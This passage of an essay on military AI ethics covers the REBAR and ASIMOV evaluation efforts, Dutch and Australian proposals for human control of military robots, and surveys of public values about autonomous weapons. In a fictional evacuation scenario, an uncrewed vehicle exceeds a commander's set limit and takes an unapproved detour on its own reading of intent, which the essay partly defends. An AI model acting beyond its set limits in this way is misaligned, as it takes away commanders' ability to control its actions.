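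The Pentagon also has a toolkit for responsible AI, but *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) counts it among frameworks that are mostly qualitative and don't produce measurable results. Older engineering measures don't fill this gap. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the Pentagon's usual scale for technology maturity does not capture how unpredictably AI can fail in new situations.

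### Measuring ethical difficulty

DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme tries to supply such measurements by assessing how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a system is to carry it out. It does not build autonomous systems. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for the programme that December. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, gives its length as 24 months.

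REBAR, which DARPA also funded, has the same aim, although the paper does not mention ASIMOV. Diller and colleagues broke the Pentagon's five principles down into 135 things a computer can observe in a simulation, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. They then had a simulated drone search for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, in 215 versions of a scenario with civilians nearby.

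The drone was good at recognising objects and completing its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. This result is useful because testing only for mission success would have made the drone look ready.

REBAR rates the difficulty of each condition, such as rain or altitude, and uses the lowest rating for the whole task. In one of the paper's examples, a task is rated only 20 out of 100 because the rain is light, although the drone's altitude and the time of day would each rate about 50 or more. This is a cautious way to score success, since a drone that passes gets credit only for the easiest condition. It is less suited to interpreting failure, because a drone that fails an "easy" task may have faced a much harder condition.

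Failing a check can even raise a drone's score. Suppose a task has three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. A drone that passes them all scores 30, the lowest of the three. If it fails the easiest check, REBAR ignores that check and the score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure, the share of checks passed, falls from 100 to 67 percent. Diller and colleagues report both numbers, but a commander who looked only at the score would choose the worse drone.

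They acknowledge that breaking principles down in this way takes a great deal of expert labour, and that a simulation cannot show whether a physical off-switch works. The difficulty ratings also depend on human choices. Fog makes a vehicle harder to see, but it does not obviously make the mission more ethically difficult, and deciding whether to strike a commander in a house full of children is difficult even in clear weather.

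### Limits that resist numbers

Human Rights Watch warns that civilian protection could weaken if states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. The ambulance requirement carries this risk. Its maximum miss rate of 1 in 100 is a standard for accepting equipment, not permission to attack one ambulance in every hundred. Soldiers must still verify each target, but a commander who has read the test report may be tempted to think the software has already done so.

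*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes a way for software to weigh ethical considerations while it simulates many possible plans. A consideration that hardly varies gets little weight, so casualties count for less if they are high in every scenario. This makes some sense for ranking the plans, since casualties don't help to tell them apart. But a ranking can leave out whether any plan is acceptable, and the right decision may be to reject them all.

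Akay and colleagues would leave the commander to judge any principle that nobody can measure and to make the final choice. Athena's designers can give a similar answer, because the tool looks for symbols and signs of surrender and leaves the decision to attack to a person. This is the best defence of turning ethics into requirements, since an army can test whether software recognises a red crescent without claiming that the software can calculate whether an attack is justified.

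This division of work succeeds only if the commander has time for the judgments that can't be quantified. A screen that shows a blast estimate and a confidence score can make a decision look nearly finished. For planned strikes, an army could set the system to pass on an order only after the approving officer has written a sentence explaining why the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Officers might paste in the same sentence each time, but an inspector could easily spot that.

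## Dividing tasks between people and machines by design

Athena leaves the decision to attack to a person, but a robot that drives or flies itself makes many smaller decisions that never appear on anyone's screen, such as whether to slow down, take a detour or fly low over a house. Some of these can also endanger people. Two groups of researchers have proposed ways to decide in advance which of these decisions a machine may make.

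*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by the Dutch group of van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, starts from "meaningful human control", the demand that people understand, direct and answer for a system's use of force rather than merely press a button. It also applies this demand to unarmed systems. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), by the Australian group of Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, proposes replacing meaningful human control by extending mission command to robots, which would receive an aim and limits instead of detailed instructions.

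### Finding the moral decisions in a mission

The Dutch framework defines a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as life, safety or privacy. It requires people to make all such decisions but allows a machine to carry out one that a person made earlier. A guided torpedo that hits the ship a crew chose is carrying out the crew's decision. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat comes closer to deciding for itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that no sharp line separates these cases and leave the question to expert judgment.

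To find the moral decisions in a mission, designers first establish what the machine can sense and how it plans and learns. They then write scenarios with military experts, including some where things go wrong, and ask who decides what, with which information and how much time. Finally, they look for moments when one value has to be sacrificed for another. Sending a robot to search a house for terrorists may sacrifice the residents' privacy for the neighbourhood's safety, so a person should decide whether it goes in.

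The definition is very broad, because nearly everything a robot does in war affects someone's safety, even how fast it crosses rubble on the way to a casualty. Taken literally, the framework would leave machines almost nothing to decide. Designers would have to choose how strongly a decision must affect people before it counts as a moral decision, and the framework has no method for doing so.

### Patterns for sharing a task

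Designers then pick a "team design pattern", a reusable way of dividing work between people and machines. The table applies the main patterns to a surveillance drone that may come across civilians.

| Pattern | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Joint decision | Software compares flight plans and their risks, and an officer chooses | The officer neither ignores the advice nor follows it blindly |
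| Takeover | The drone flies alone until the operator notices civilians and chooses the altitude | The operator notices in time |
| Decision beforehand | The operator forbids low flight over civilians, and the drone obeys | The operator foresaw the situation |
| Decision beforehand with a last check | The operator sets the rule and also confirms at the critical moment | A working radio link and enough time |
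| Machine alert | The drone recognises a moral issue and asks the operator | The software recognises the issue |
| Artificial morality | The drone weighs the values and picks the altitude itself | The software's model of morality is right |

Many researchers reject artificial morality as incompatible with human control because the machine makes the moral decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider the technology immature, but suggest that people might still have indirect control if they supplied all the values in the model. DARPA's triage researchers do something somewhat similar when they match an AI to a medic.

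*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyses a weakness of the takeover pattern in a mathematical model of civilian AI. A person deciding whether to hand a case to a machine sees only some of the case's features, and must treat all cases that look the same alike. Suppose a drone operator gets 100 alerts of "people ahead", of which 95 concern farmers at work and five concern funerals. If nothing on the screen tells them apart, the operator has to take over all 100 times to be sure of catching the funerals. Letting the drone signal when to take over helps only if its software can recognise a funeral.

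Greenwood and colleagues also show that a human-machine team can perform much worse with the most accurate machine than with one designed for the cases people hand over. An army that buys the drone that scores best when tested alone may therefore get the wrong one.

Deciding beforehand requires foresight. In the follow-up paper *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) discuss the Harpy, a weapon that circles for up to two hours looking for a particular kind of radar and then attacks it without human approval. They consider the Harpy controllable because the operator need only predict two hours ahead and because it is not meant for unpredictable places such as cities. By contrast, if a drone on a preplanned route meets an unforeseen funeral procession, the operator may have lost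 meaningful control.

The three researchers advise using the simplest form of control unless there is a compelling reason not to, such as jammed radios, a need for silence, an attack too fast for human reactions, or too many robots to supervise.

### Measuring whether control was meaningful

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures for laboratory tests. Experienced control is how far people feel in control, measured by questionnaires and interviews. Moral ability is whether people had the expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well. In a values evaluation, team members say afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

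The measures can give conflicting results, and moral ability matters most. An operator who approves every request from a reliable robot may feel fully in control but understand very little. Asking people afterwards is also risky, because a decision that turned out well by chance tends to look right.

The researchers tried out part of the framework with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. In the scenario, teams of three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots searched for victims or gathered intelligence about the attackers. The soldiers felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. Several said human control mattered, but they didn't want it to add to their workload by making them approve many of the robot's activities.

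These comments gave the designers useful requirements, such as showing each robot's location and limiting the number of messages. They don't show that the patterns work, because the researchers had not yet assigned the teams any pattern. The 2025 follow-up sorts human control into five patterns but reports no experiment. It calls the most ambitious one, in which people and machines work together like a human team, "not yet feasible". That judgment dates from 2024 and may already be too pessimistic about software, though getting a robot to clear a building alongside soldiers is much harder.

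### Evacuating a wounded soldier

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional mission. An explosion knocks a soldier unconscious, and he needs surgery immediately. Helicopters can't come because of anti-aircraft missiles, and sending soldiers with him would take them out of the battle. The commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle and explains the mission to it aloud.

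The vehicle proposes three routes. One is fast but crosses open ground, another runs partly under trees, and the last is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report at once if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle confirms the order and drives off.

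On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey. It decides this alone and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle requests approval, but the message fails because it is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, inferring that the commander wanted to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. Partway through the detour, the commander receives the request and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

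The commander decides the mission's purpose, the route and the acceptable risk, and remains responsible for the result. The vehicle sets its speed, steers around obstacles and adjusts its sensors. When it crosses a limit, it has to refer back to the commander if it can.

The order has gaps that a designer should notice. Read literally, the 5 percent limit applies only to leaving the route, so the vehicle could slow down a great deal without exceeding it. The order also includes no instructions for a radio failure, although jamming is common in war. And every report requires a radio signal, which could give away the position of a vehicle meant to stay hidden.

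### The same mission under both proposals

Applied to the evacuation, the two proposals agree about most decisions:

| Decision | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the soldier by robot | Commander | Commander |
| Choosing the route | Commander, with the vehicle's analysis | Commander, with the vehicle's analysis |
| Slowing down because of dust | Vehicle, carrying out the commander's choice of concealment over speed | Vehicle, within its limits |
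| Taking the detour with a working radio | Commander | Commander, on the vehicle's recommendation |
| Taking the detour without a radio | Vehicle, but only by a rule the commander set beforehand | Vehicle, according to its reading of the commander's intent |

The two papers differ about the detour in the dead zone. The 2025 follow-up suggests that an unforeseen situation can mean a loss of control. Hepworth and colleagues treat the same kind of situation as a chance for "disciplined initiative", the duty of a good subordinate to act when orders no longer fit. Hussein Abbass is an author of both papers, so the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest.

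The Dutch framework provides no good option if the commander set no rule. The vehicle could stop and wait, but under the framework not acting is also a moral decision, and waiting could kill the soldier. The command proposal works better in this case because it allows the vehicle to continue.

Its criticism of human control is less convincing. Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and argue that this fails when an enemy jams the radio. But the Dutch framework explicitly includes decisions made beforehand as part of human control, and these don't depend on radio contact.

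Which proposal is safer depends on what happens if the machine does nothing. A patient can die if an ambulance is stranded, so a vehicle that has lost contact should have some freedom to continue. People are usually no worse off if a weapon holds its fire, so it should not attack based on its own interpretation of what a commander would have wanted. Hepworth and colleagues go too far in presenting their approach as a basis for all military AI.

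Defence against missiles is the main exception, since a ship that holds fire can be sunk, but people can still decide where the machine may act and against which targets. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun that defends against incoming missiles, fires by itself only in open waters, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

The commander could have removed most of the disagreement about the evacuation by adding one sentence to the order, allowing the vehicle to take detours of up to 15 percent if the radio failed, as long as the soldier remained stable. That instruction would count as human control under the Dutch framework and as a clear limit under the Australian one.

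### Approving without looking

The commander's approval of the detour came too late to be much of a decision, since refusing would have meant sending a wounded man back towards a fallen tree. Michael Boardman and David McNeish, scientists at Britain's defence laboratory, discuss a worse form of this problem, "nominal" human control, in which people are present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list six conditions that together indicate how much control someone has:

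- freedom to choose among the possible actions
- the ability to change what the system does
- enough time
- an understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

An operator who approves requests without reading them may have the first three and still lack the others.

Frequent requests make careless approval more likely. If each of the five robots in the Dutch scenario asked for permission every two minutes, the three soldiers would have to answer 150 requests an hour, or 50 each, while searching a damaged building. If the robots asked only when they crossed an important limit, the soldiers could give each request more attention. This is an advantage of the command proposal, though the Dutch group reached a similar conclusion when its soldiers complained about workload, and it suggested making more decisions beforehand.

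Neither proposal guarantees that people will read the few requests they do get. An article in the Australian Army's journal suggested exercises with flawed recommendations as a remedy for deskilling. The army could also use these exercises to test whether operators read the requests, by counting how many reject, say, a detour through a marked minefield. This would measure moral ability much better than asking operators whether they felt in control.

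### Can a robot share a commander's intent?

Mission command normally depends on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't trust its commander. They think the commander's confidence in the machine is enough if the machine is reliable and people oversee it. Robert Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" to whether machines could satisfy each of four other principles: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to yes, with qualifications for shared understanding and disciplined initiative.

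The main support for this change is the evacuation story, which is weak evidence. It illustrates what sharing an intent would look like, but it doesn't show that a machine would do so, because the authors decided how the vehicle would behave.

If the soldier died halfway to the hospital, the vehicle might drive on, like the weapon that attacks a bridge even though the bridge no longer matters. If the vehicle passed two wounded civilians who would fit in the back, the instruction "save the life" would not cover them, but a human driver would at least see that there was a decision to make.

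To handle these cases well, a machine needs a good enough model of why the commander gave the order to recognise when the order no longer serves its purpose. It doesn't need to care about the soldier. Researchers could test how well the vehicle handles such cases by giving it and experienced drivers the same order, introducing changes that the order didn't mention, and having officers judge the responses without knowing which came from the machine. If the vehicle did as well as the drivers, the objection that it can't truly share an intent would matter little for evacuations.

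Perfect control is also too high a standard for machines, because officers don't have it over people. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) describes the control that army commanders exert through today's procedures as "acceptable, albeit not absolute". But if a vehicle carries out an order wrongly, commanders have only its log to examine, and can't ask it to explain the mistake or discipline it as they could a lieutenant.

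### Whose values go into the design

Both proposals require someone to decide how to weigh a delay for a wounded soldier against his unit's safety. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed for computer systems, is a method for answering such questions before engineers build anything. As Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) explains in *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems*, designers move back and forth between identifying the values at stake, studying what the people concerned think about those values, and examining how the technology supports or harms them. The people concerned include indirect stakeholders, who never use the system but live with its effects.

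Even a small part can favour one group over another. Some pistols have a safety catch built into the trigger, which prevents accidental shots, protecting the user and bystanders. But Boshuijzen-van Burken points out that it also lets the user fire sooner, with no separate catch to switch off, which may make the target less safe.

For *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) asked 239 people at the Dutch defence ministry, 149 of them military, to read about a drone protecting a convoy near Mosul. The drone attacks an approaching car, killing four people who seem to be armed insurgents and five children playing near the road. In some versions a person operated the drone, and in others it was autonomous. Participants rated statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). In a separate study, 294 civilians recruited online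 did the same.

| Average rating | Defence staff, human-operated | Defence staff, autonomous | Civilians, human-operated | Civilians, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24 to 28 | 29 | 31 |
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67 to 72 | 58 | 66 to 70 |
| The drone is to blame | 23 | 15 to 18 | 29 | About 50 |

The same nine people died in every version, so the defence staff's lower dignity ratings for the autonomous drone can't come from a belief that it was less accurate. They seem to have objected to the absence of a human decision, as Heyns and Asaro do. The civilians saw no difference in dignity but blamed the autonomous drone far more than the human-operated one. The statement about blame mentioned only the drone, so the defence staff's low blame ratings may mean that they blamed the people who sent it.

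Verdiesen and colleagues warn that neither sample was representative and that they had not tested whether their questions measured the values properly. As the next step, they recommend a "value hierarchy", which turns a value into norms and each norm into design requirements. If the value is dignity, a norm might be that a person must consider every attack on people, and a requirement might be that the weapon stays locked until an officer has confirmed the target and checked who is nearby. Athena's designers similarly turned concerns into requirements. Writing out the steps lets a critic accept the value but reject the norm, and the civilians' dignity ratings give some reason to reject this one.

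### When values conflict

In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) gave 1,980 Australians a budget to improve two machines, a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs. The budget covered at most about a quarter of the available features, so participants had to prioritize, whereas surveys like the Dutch one let people call everything important.

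For the submarine, 31 percent bought no additional human control, 61 percent paid for it to ask permission when it was less than 99 percent certain, and 7 percent wanted it to always ask. For the drone, 40 percent bought video recordings of the bombings, 39 percent an emergency communication system, and 28 percent human help with decisions. Many who chose recordings wanted to check afterwards whether the drone had hit the right target or committed a war crime.

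Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that other values matter to the public at least as much as human control. But the results support this only at the prices the researchers set, and more people might have bought human control if it had been cheaper. Participants also read that the drone already hit its intended target 98 percent of the time, which made it more reasonable to spend the money on batteries or cameras instead.

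The paper describes a third of the participants as opposed to autonomous systems, but 25 percent of the whole sample opposed them only if they were no better than people at detecting and striking targets. The other 8 percent were opposed even if the machines were better. For most of the public, then, the objection seems to be about performance, while for Heyns it is about who may decide to kill.

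Someone also has to choose the options the public is offered. Here, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners proposed the features at an earlier online session. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues report in *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation* that this group was generally concerned about the environment and about geopolitical and economic stability. This may be why the public could choose a clasp that lets the bomber spread seeds, which 18 percent did. The options did not include a drone that would not fly near schools, except perhaps through a general limit on where it operates.

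Although voting and budgets can reasonably settle how much an army should spend on batteries, they are a bad way to settle protections that the law guarantees, because the people who would lose those protections are usually not among the voters. As in triage, designers should make the legal protections non-negotiable and let people trade off only what remains. For the evacuation vehicle, soldiers could decide in advance how much delay they would accept to stay concealed. Any of them might be the casualty or one of the comrades left behind, so they have a reason to consider the interests of both.

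Better engineering can sometimes remove a conflict. A small relay drone above the dead zone would have let the commander answer in time, provided it didn't reveal the vehicle's position.

Civilians who live where the fighting takes place are the hardest people to include. The Dutch framework recommends bringing in representatives of civilians, but the participants in its own values workshop were the eight soldiers. Secrecy makes including civilians harder, and Boshuijzen-van Burken identifies it as a threat to the whole method because weapons design is classified. An army can't show a secret drone to the villagers it will fly over, but it can ask people who have lived under drones elsewhere what they feared and what would have helped.
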